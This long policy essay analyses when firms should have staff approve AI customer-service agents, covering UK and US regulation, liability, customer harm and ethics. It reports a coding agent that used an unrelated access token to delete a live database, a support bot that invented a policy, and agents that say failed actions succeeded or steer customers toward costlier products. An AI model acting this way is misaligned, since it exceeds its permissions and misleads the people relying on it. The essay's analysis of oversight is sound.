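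The CMA does enforce consumer law, though the maximum fine is a poor guide to what a typical breach costs a firm. It can now decide whether a firm has broken the law and fine it without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by mid-October. Since April 2026, it had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million.

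The CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A contract may let the lender recover its losses from the supplier, but SCL's *When AI Acts* explains that it does not remove the lender's liability to the regulator. The software cannot be liable either because, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, AI tools have no legal personality of their own. Bristows advises businesses to have humans review an agent's decisions "where necessary", which leaves them to work out where review is needed.

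### Approval by the customer

British regulators do discuss approval before an action when the agent belongs to the customer. On 30 October 2026, the CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where they coordinate their work. The statement covers personal AI agents, which act for a consumer rather than a firm. It explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together as use grows. On 16 November, a DRCF letter (2026) to ministers set out what the regulators expect of the companies bringing such agents to market.

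The CMA (2026) gave a more concrete account in its statement on Meta's launch of its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. It insisted that users must be able to control easily what the agent can access and how much it does alone, and encouraged them to check which actions need their approval. The FCA's guidance for consumers, as described in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), lists several ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance. The FCA thus treats limits as an alternative to approving each transaction, even when the agent is spending the consumer's money.

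Customer approval and employee approval serve different purposes, so these statements don't prove that a firm's employees must approve its own agent's work. A customer's approval establishes that the customer wanted the transaction, which no employee can establish for them. An employee's approval is a form of quality control, and the firm has other ways to control quality. The law firm Ashurst reports that a policy paper the CMA published with its March guidance does list "mandatory confirmation" among the safeguards for an agent that switches providers and makes purchases on a consumer's behalf, but the natural person to ask for that confirmation is the consumer.

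Some borrowers will also have an AI agent write to the lender on their behalf. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. If a borrower's agent accepts lower instalments over a longer term, the lender needs evidence that the borrower agreed to those terms. It could get that evidence by asking the borrower to confirm, but not by having its own staff review the agreement.

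### Senior managers and the FCA

In finance, individuals can also be held liable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a regulated firm is accountable for a defined part of the business. The FCA can act against a manager personally if the firm breaches its rules in that area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, confirmed in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents.

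This makes approval attractive to a manager, since a record that an employee approved each action looks like proof of care. But the regime has never required such approval for the work of human staff. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* notes that it has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally, and that it accommodates delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. A manager has to show effective oversight and an understanding of the risks. For a lender's agent, the evidence could include test results, the limits on its tools, regular samples of its decisions and a record of what the firm did when it found errors. Approval may be one of the reasonable steps, but a manager who relied on it would also need to know whether the approvers were catching errors.

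The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) takes the same approach. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether they build the system or buy it. According to Albu, the firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls it needs to manage those risks, both in real time and in stress situations. To manage risks in real time, a firm cannot rely only on a quarterly review for risks that develop faster than that. However, a refund tool that suspends itself after an unusual number of payments also works in real time, without an employee watching each payment.

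Financial firms are also subject to the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The duty concerns results, so if borrowers with mental health problems keep abandoning the lender's automated relief process, the lender may be in breach even if staff approved every decision the agent made. Those borrowers left before the agent made a decision that staff could review.

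Managers have some reason to be unsure how much oversight is enough. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI. In mid-November, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings on good practice in AI use still left its expectations largely unclear. The FCA has since added examples of good and poor practice for agents, in which it says that agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. Managers who are unsure of the standard and fear blame may require human approval for everything, but adding an approver does not make the standard any clearer. Their uncertainty is a reason to ask the regulator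 or document the choice of controls.

### The Mills Review and agents that act alone

The FCA has also considered what happens to accountability when nobody approves an agent's actions. On 6 July 2026, it published the final report of the Mills Review, an inquiry led by Sheldon Mills into how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. Mills describes five roles for the human, which Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* sets out in order of increasing autonomy for the AI:

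| Human role | Division of work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool |
| Collaborator | The human and the AI plan and act together |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the human decides |
| Approver | The AI prepares or initiates actions and the human authorises them |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors outcomes |

The approver gives approval in advance. The observer monitors the system live or reviews samples, so a person still oversees it even at the end of the scale. Mills does not propose to forbid the observer level or write a separate rulebook for it. The report concludes that the existing framework remains sound and that firms and individuals must still answer for the results, even when they cannot directly control how a model behaves or changes. However, Mills expects accountability to become harder to demonstrate as firms move towards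 the observer level. For example, a senior manager may struggle to show meaningful control over a model that its supplier keeps changing.

According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), Mills regards a human in the loop as a safeguard only if the reviewer has the right information and can question what the AI produces. Firms should therefore decide where they need approval, what the approver should see and how to record a challenge, based on the risk of the activity and whether an action can be reversed. Routine tasks that are easy to undo could then be automated more, while tasks where the value is high or the outcome matters a great deal to the customer would have stronger human controls.

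Mills also explains how liability can lead firms to require human approval for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. A regulated firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent is likely to demand human confirmation at each step of a transaction, which Mills sees as friction that slows the move to greater autonomy. The demand can still be rational, because a customer's authenticated confirmation is evidence that they authorised a payment, and that may decide who bears the loss if it goes wrong. But this justifies only one confirmation, by the customer, when the money moves. A clear agreement about who bears which losses would remove much of the need for the others.

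### Credit refusals and hiring in the United States

American regulators also hold companies responsible for their agents. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that liability under consumer protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. The more specific areas of credit and hiring show what a human approver can and cannot contribute to compliance.

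In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, those reasons must name the actual factors, such as too short a credit history or too much existing debt. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

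The duty applies whether a person or a program refuses the loan, and neither the Act nor Regulation B requires a person to approve the refusal or write the notice. Human approval may not even help, because an employee who signs an agent's refusal does not know the reasons for it if nobody can interpret the model behind it. The employee might find a plausible reason in the file, such as a recent missed payment, but giving that reason does not satisfy the rule if it played no part in the decision. The lender needs a model from which it can accurately extract the main reasons for a refusal, and tests to confirm that the notices match them. If it can't explain the model's refusals, it should not use the model to refuse people.

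If the lender in the running example operated in the United States, it would not owe such a notice for every refusal. Regulation B's definition of an adverse action excludes action or forbearance on an account in connection with a default or delinquency on that account. If the agent refused lower instalments to a borrower who was already behind on the loan, the lender would therefore generally not have to give reasons, although this may be the most important decision the agent makes.

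In hiring, the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023, he sued Workday in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

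Workday responded that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to proceed. She accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that its software took part in choosing candidates instead of just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in July 2025 she extended it to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

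The case is still useful for thinking about oversight because much of it concerns disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Suppose a screening agent rejects 60% of applicants under 40 and 75% of those over 40. A recruiter who approved each rejection would see one CV at a time, and almost every rejection might look reasonable. An analyst who compared the two rates could notice the gap in an afternoon. The analyst is also a human overseer, but reviews the decisions as a whole and does not have to approve any of them.

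### When liability justifies a person

Liability is a good reason to require human approval before an AI agent acts when a competent person could recognise the breach from the file, the firm could not properly undo it afterwards, and software could not reliably rule it out. Decisions that depend on an open-ended legal standard often meet these conditions. For example, the FCA's consumer credit rules require lenders to treat customers in or approaching arrears with forbearance and due consideration. No test suite can cover every combination of illness, debt and family circumstances that might change what this duty requires.

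When the same error recurs across customers, testing usually works better than having a person approve each answer. Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about a written policy, and a tester asking it a list of fare questions could have found the mistake before any customer did. Fixing such a mistake once helps every later customer, while an approver has to catch it each time.

Limiting what an agent can do works better than requiring approval for each step when the main risk is an action the agent never needs to take. Brinsa describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a credential problem in April 2026, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Step-by-step approval might have prevented this if the engineer had understood what the command would delete, but a token without permission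 to delete live data would have prevented it even if no one was paying attention.

Insurance suits rare losses that money can fully repair, such as compensation for an occasional wrong statement about a fee. It does not help a customer whose harm is lasting, and FCA rules prohibit firms from insuring against FCA fines. An insurer may also ask for evidence of testing and monitoring before it will cover an agent, in which case the firm cannot use a policy as a substitute for them.

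The lender has little reason to have a person approve every answer about charges. The agent can take the figures directly from the account and the fee schedule, and the lender can test it on past disputes, sample its replies and honour any wrong answers it gives. The £50 cap on refunds limits the size of each error but not the number of errors, and 2,000 wrong refunds of £50 would cost £100,000. A daily limit on total refunds would contain that loss more cheaply than paying someone to approve each one. Borrowers would still need a way to appeal when the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

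Liability gives the lender a better reason to involve an employee before it refuses payment relief, because the legal standard calls for judgment and a default may be hard to undo. But few borrowers in difficulty will pursue a claim, so the lender could expect to pay little for wrong refusals even if they do serious damage. The lender therefore has to consider the harm to borrowers when it decides how much oversight this task needs.

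## Harm to customers

An AI agent harms a customer when it leaves them worse off than correct handling of their case would have. The loss can be money, health, privacy or time. The standard is correct handling because a customer's satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether they were harmed. A borrower may be furious when the lender rightly refuses a refund, but they have lost nothing. If the lender owes a borrower £24 and the agent refunds only £12, the borrower has lost £12, even if they thank the agent.

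Customer harm often occurs alongside dislike of AI and damage to the firm's reputation, and firms tend to treat all three as one problem. A firm may spend money to protect its reputation, but that is a commercial decision and is weak evidence of how much danger its customers are in. Some of the worst harm produces no bad publicity because the customers never find out about it.

### The Cursor support bot

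In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, which said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Word spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users cancelled their subscriptions.

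Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. His correction came three hours after the bot's claim began to circulate, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. He later attributed the logouts to a security update, according to eWeek. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that Anysphere fixed the bug, announced refunds for affected users and began to label AI-generated support replies.

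The case became a standard warning about AI in customer service, but most of the damage was to Anysphere. Its customers were misled about a policy for a few hours, and those who cancelled could subscribe again. An employee who approved each reply might have stopped the mistake, if they knew there was no such policy. Restricting the bot to a published list of policies would have cost less and covered every reply. Neither measure would have fixed the logouts that customers had written in about. To fix those, Anysphere needed someone to notice that many people were suddenly asking the same question.

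Sam could only write emails. If it had been given a full agent's tools, it might have enforced the policy it invented, for instance by suspending accounts that were open on two machines. Customers would have lost access to their work, and an apology on Reddit would not have restored that access.

### Kinds of harm

False information harms customers when they act on it, as when the traveller in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* bought full-price tickets. It can also stop them from taking steps such as asking for a refund.

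A wrongful refusal denies the customer something they should have had, such as a refund, a treatment or lower instalments. The firm has less incentive to look for wrongful refusals than for wrong payments, because each refusal saves it money. It also tends to get a distorted picture of these refusals, since it hears only from customers who are able and willing to challenge them.

Mistaken or unauthorised transactions are more visible. The agent may refund the wrong customer, cancel the wrong booking or take an action nobody requested. Agents that don't deal with customers can also harm them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS. Such a database usually holds the records of the company's clients, so deleting it can disrupt people who have never interacted with the agent.

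An agent can also disclose private data. If the lender's agent opens the wrong account, it may tell one borrower about another's arrears or illness. The lender can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot undo the disclosure. Oversight after the event therefore does little for the person whose data was disclosed, though it can protect later customers. Limiting the agent to the account of the customer who has logged in is better protection.

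Finally, customers may be unable to reach anyone who can fix an error, which makes other harms last longer. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare AI startup, told Goldman about a persistent fault in Cursor. Support kept sending her the same canned reply, which she took to be AI-generated, and she stopped using the tool. A firm that measures how many conversations its agent closes without staff could count a case like hers as a success.

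The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the policy paper that accompanied its March guidance, describes ways of harming customers that are harder to see in a single case. It mostly concerns agents that act for consumers, but much of it applies to a firm's own agents. One concern is steering, where an agent that pursues a commercial target may guide people towards products that earn the firm more and suit them less. Personalisation makes this harder for them to notice. The lender's agent might describe a longer repayment term, which brings in more interest, and leave out a payment holiday. Every sentence it wrote could be true, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would approve the message.

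The CMA also warns that people who keep delegating may become worse at spotting errors, and that opaque decisions can be harder to contest. Both effects would weaken appeals to a human as a safeguard, because customers have to suspect that something is wrong before they appeal. The paper also discusses pricing agents, which may weaken competition without any agreement between firms if they learn from one another's prices. An employee who approved each price would see nothing odd, because the harm appears only when prices are compared across the market.

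### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The most serious allegations that software has contributed to wrongful refusals come from American health insurance. One tool at issue is nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. It is not an agent, because it only makes predictions, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that it predates the current generation of AI. An agent that decided claims could also wrongly refuse care, with fewer people involved.

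The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians' judgment and threatened to fire employees who deviated from it. They also allege that patients who won an appeal were soon denied again.

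UnitedHealth denies the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, but admits that Lokken had the fractures and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. Optum, the UnitedHealth division to which naviHealth belongs, says that nH Predict supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

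No court has found that the tool caused wrongful denials. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota assumed the allegations were true, as courts must when deciding whether to dismiss claims. It dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces state law, and let two contract claims proceed. These rest on policy documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions.

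According to ArentFox Schiff, a Senate subcommittee concluded in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but it does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong, or whether they resulted from the software or from a change in the insurer's policy. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help answer these questions, including some from before 2019 and performance reviews of the staff who handled these claims.

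The case is far from a verdict. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask for certification as a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September moved one deadline for expert evidence and required the parties to propose changes to the others, so those dates may slip.

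News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and the reversal rate does not show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high an estimate for the rest.

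According to Potter, private Medicare insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. High reversal rates are therefore common in this market, and a high rate alone doesn't show that an algorithm is worse than the people it assists. Still, insurers refused over 300,000 requests that they or an appeal body later approved, and most patients never challenged the decision. Some reversals may reflect documents that a doctor sent in later rather than a mistake on the original file.

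### Five features that decide how much oversight a harm warrants

Severity, the size of the loss to one customer, determines how much a firm should spend to prevent a single error. If checking an action costs £2 and the agent makes a harmful mistake once in 200 actions, the firm spends £400 for each mistake prevented, even if the reviewer catches every one. That is far too much to prevent a wrong £12 fee, but very little to prevent a default that would lead to someone losing their home.

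Reversibility, meaning whether the firm can put the harm right afterwards, matters more than severity in deciding whether to check an action before or after it is taken. An insurer can pay a hospital bill late, with interest, but it can't undo the harm to a patient who missed care. The Minnesota court made this distinction when it considered whether the patients had to complete every stage of appeal before they could sue. It looked for injury "that cannot be remedied by later payment of the benefits requested" and accepted that the complaint described such injury, since some patients who went without care had allegedly got worse or died. Where later payment would fully compensate the customer, review after the action and a working appeal can be enough.

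Whether a firm can rely on complaints to detect an agent's errors depends on whether customers notice them. Suppose staff recognise a fault after five complaints. If one in ten harmed customers complains, the fault will have harmed about 50 people by then. If only 0.2% complain, it will have harmed about 2,500. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the agent's answers would find the fifth faulty one after about 100 customers had been harmed, whether or not anyone complained, provided the reviewer can recognise the fault. Complaints are therefore better for detecting obvious errors, such as a double charge, but sample review is much better for errors that look like ordinary refusals.

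Reach is the number of customers one fault affects. A fault with wide reach, such as a mistake in a fee schedule, is worth preventing even when the harm to each customer is small. It calls for early detection and a way to stop the agent, rather than approval of each action. Faults with narrow reach are harder to deal with because they may never recur. If an error depends on one borrower's unusual combination of illness and debts, correcting the agent afterwards may help nobody else.

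The same mistake can do more harm to a vulnerable customer. Losing £50 is more serious for someone who can't pay for heating, and harder to reverse if it makes them miss the rent. People who are ill, grieving or in debt are also less likely to check or contest a decision. But the CMA observes that people with less time or confidence already do worse when they have to compare offers and resolve complaints by themselves, and that agents could help them. A lender that kept its agent away from vulnerable borrowers might therefore make them wait for a service that everyone else gets immediately.

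For the consumer lender's three tasks, the features look roughly like this:

| | Answers about charges | Refunds up to £50 | Payment relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually the amount of the fee | At most £50 each time | Default, further debt |
| Reversibility | Easy, unless the borrower has acted on the answer | Easy: the lender can pay later | Hard once missed payments lead to other debts |
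| Can the borrower notice? | Often not | They see a refusal, but may not know it is wrong | They see a refusal, but rarely know the criteria |
| Reach of one fault | Everyone who asks about that fee | Everyone with the same kind of fee | Varies: a faulty rule affects many, a misread case only one |
| Vulnerability | Mixed | Mixed, higher among those who pay late | High |

Mistakes in payment relief do more severe harm, are harder to reverse and affect more vulnerable customers than mistakes in the other two tasks, so having a person review each case before the decision could be worth the cost. In the other two tasks, the main danger is a fault that nobody notices for months, which an employee can find by reading a sample each day.

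These features describe how bad an error would be. The lender also needs to know how often its agent makes one.

### How reliable customer-service agents are

Researchers test such agents on simulated customers. The best-known tests belong to the τ-bench family, which began in 2024. Each task has a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and a database with the true state of their account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical failures, including wrong information, policy breaches, unfinished transactions and misunderstandings of what the customer wants.

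*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder and closer to the lender's situation. In its banking tasks, an agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 interlinked documents while updating customers' accounts. In results published in March 2026, the best models completed about 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of a test from the same framework. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. The best agent still failed almost half the time, although performance had doubled in nine months if the two versions are comparable.

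*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of how agents perform when they repeat the same task. Its 507 tasks cover online retail, travel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. A language model played the customer and disclosed some facts only if the agent asked for them. A program then checked the database, and the agent passed only if it had made every required change and no others. In 30 tasks, its final message also had to meet conditions such as keeping information confidential. Each model tried each task 20 times from the same starting point.

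Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts. It did much better in retail (80.7%) than in travel booking (50.0%), where the older GPT-5.4 reached 68.1%. A firm therefore can't infer from an overall score how an agent will handle the firm's own requests.

The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on a third of the tasks every time or on every task a third of the time. Repeating the tasks shows which is closer to the truth. Researchers write pass@1 for the average success rate on one attempt and pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If an agent had the same probability p of success on every task, and each attempt were independent, its pass^k would be pᵏ. At 66.5% per attempt, its pass^20 would be 0.03%. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 was 47.5%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

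| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at about 241 tasks. If a firm could identify such requests in advance, it could let the agent handle them alone and give the rest to staff. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of all tasks at least once, but only about 55 tasks every time. A reviewer would have to check nearly all of that model's work to catch its errors.

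An individual customer usually asks once, so their risk depends on the success rate for a single attempt. Repeated attempts matter to the firm, which has to decide from a limited number of tests whether the agent is fit for a task. One success proves very little, and even 20 out of 20 leaves room for doubt, because an agent with a 5% failure rate will pass all 20 about 36% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench retail test, which already showed a gap between single and repeated success: GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed only 25% of tasks on all eight attempts.

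Some of the agents' failures can be hard for customers and employees to notice. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the main problem was that it did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Agents in this situation sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. A customer might then read that a refund is on its way and discover weeks later that it never arrived. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so an employee who read only the conversation could easily approve them.

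These scores don't translate directly into a share of customers harmed. The tasks need four to nine actions on average, whereas many real customers only want to know what a charge is for. The simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones because they cooperate and never change their minds. Some failures would only require the customer to send a second email. Li and colleagues also did not test two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The results are still strong evidence against letting an agent handle complex requests alone on the basis of a good demonstration.

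The lender can run the same kind of test on its own past cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately, including error severity and how long the agent takes to return to a safe state. Setting the minimum first prevents managers from choosing a threshold afterwards to suit their preference, whether they are keen to launch and would accept 93% or are reluctant and would reject 99%.

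### Errors by human staff

An agent's error rate means little without the error rate of the staff who would otherwise do the work for comparison. The scores above compare models only with one another. To measure its own staff's error rate, a firm has to know the right answer to each request, which ordinary call records usually don't include.

A firm that demands near-perfect accuracy from an agent but has never tested its employees' accuracy is comparing the agent with an ideal. If the agent makes fewer errors than the employees do, and the errors are equally severe, keeping it away from customers causes more harm.

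The lender could settle this for its own business by having both its staff and the agent decide 300 past fee disputes for which an expert panel has agreed on the answers, without showing the staff those answers. It should compare the kinds of errors as well as their number. Suppose employees wrongly refuse 6% of refunds and the agent wrongly refuses 4%. The agent is better overall, but if most of its errors involve borrowers who write poor English, a person should decide those borrowers' disputes until the lender has fixed the fault.

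### Customers who prefer a human

Some customers would rather not deal with AI because they fear being unable to reach a person. That is a real kind of harm, and a firm can address it by making staff easy to reach. Other customers simply like talking to people, which is a preference rather than a concern about harm.

A customer's preference for dealing with a person is generally a weak ground for oversight by itself, because having an employee approve the agent's messages behind the scenes does not give the customer a person to talk to. A firm can meet the preference with a staffed phone line, or decide that the line costs too much and accept losing some customers. Either way, it should at least let customers make an informed choice. Ashurst notes that the CMA wants businesses to tell consumers about an AI agent, especially where this might affect their decision to deal with the business.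 Cursor deprived customers of that information by putting the name "Sam" on its AI agent's emails.

A customer's preference for dealing with a person carries more weight if the firm has promised to respect it. UnitedHealth's policy documents told patients that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and the surviving claims in the nH Predict case depend on whether the insurer kept that promise. A patient could win on this point even if the software's estimates were accurate. Likewise, a bank that charges extra for a personal adviser owes its customers an adviser. Some laws also give customers a right to reach a person, whatever their reason.

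Customers' preference for dealing with a person is also a ground for human oversight when it affects what they disclose. A borrower might tell an employee about a miscarriage or a gambling problem but not type it into a chat window. The agent would then refuse payment relief based on an incomplete file, and an employee who later reviewed that file would find nothing wrong with the refusal. To prevent this, the lender has to offer a conversation with a person before the agent decides.

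## Ethical reasons for a human decision

Suppose the lender's agent obeyed the law and made fewer mistakes about payment relief than its staff do. Many people would still object if software alone refused relief to a borrower who had just lost a job. They might say that nobody can be held responsible for the refusal, that the borrower deserves a hearing from a person, that software overlooks unusual cases, or that managers use software to do what they would not do themselves. A person would have to do something different to meet each objection, so a firm could accept all of them without having an employee approve every decision.

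### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from answerability has three premises:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, there should be a person who can explain it and take the blame if it was wrong.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they had control over the decision, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
3. When an agent decides alone, nobody has that control.

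If all three are true, a firm that leaves serious decisions to an agent will sometimes do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named this problem. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that learns in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves as they work, but a lender that gives its agent general instructions cannot predict every loan refusal either.

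The claim that nobody has control is the weak point. Someone at the lender chose to let the agent decide, wrote its criteria and accepted that it would sometimes be wrong, even if nobody chose to refuse this particular borrower. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes causal, moral and role responsibility. A head of collections can be responsible by role for refusals they never saw, much as an editor is responsible for articles that other people wrote. Explaining a decision is also different from taking the blame for it, so a manager can owe the borrower an explanation for a freak refusal even if blaming them would be unfair. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that the responsibility gap is several distinct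 problems.

But a firm can easily give the role to someone who has no real influence over the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame when an automated system fails and so protect the system. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. News reports concentrated on the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Elish accepts that they made mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

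An employee who approves an agent's refusals could end up in the same position. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the process was meant to take five minutes instead of three hours. If the referee disagreed with a draft, the department would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read the transcript of a contested hearing, yet the referee would still have to sign the ruling. Giving the referee three hours again would restore control but remove the reason for buying the software. Matthias makes the same point about automated cancer diagnosis: if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine.

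Answerability is therefore a stronger reason to put a named person in charge of the agent, with real power over it, than to have someone approve each case. At the lender, this manager would need the power to change the criteria, remove tools and stop the agent. They would also need to read a sample of its decisions and have records good enough to explain any one of them.

The manager should not be able to escape blame by pointing at the software, although other people may let them. In an experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could delegate a task that affected someone else. After a bad outcome, they received higher rewards if a machine had caused it than if they had caused it themselves. The evidence that people delegate to machines to avoid blame is weaker. Of the participants who could delegate to a machine, 41 of 73 did so, compared with 35 of 76 who could delegate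 to another person. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### A hearing from a person

According to the argument from respect, a firm that is about to make someone's life much worse owes them both a correct outcome and the chance to put their case to someone who understands what the decision means to them and can respond. Software may process every word of a borrower's message, but on this view it does not understand what it is like to lose a home, so a human has to hear the case.

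Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the most thorough criticism of this idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is about decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare. He finds "dignity" too vague to settle much by itself, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. He also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. An official in a busy welfare office may take a dislike to a claimant, discuss their failings aloud and judge them in minutes. He thinks an impersonal machine might be easier to face, and mentions users of Woebot, an automated therapist, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

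This objection counts against requiring a human hearing for everyone, but a lender can avoid it by letting each borrower choose between typing to an agent and talking to a person.

A more serious difficulty is that agents have become better at responding. Huq was writing about models that turn a fixed set of data into a prediction. An agent built on a language model can read a borrower's explanation, ask a sensible follow-up question and change its decision. If a hearing only means that new facts can affect the outcome, an agent can provide one. But it can't provide a person at the lender who has listened and takes responsibility for the answer. Huq suspects that the wish for such a person is little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that public preferences may change. Even if preferences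 do change, lenders have good reason to respect the ones borrowers hold now, just as undertakers have good reason to respect today's funeral customs, which also change over time.

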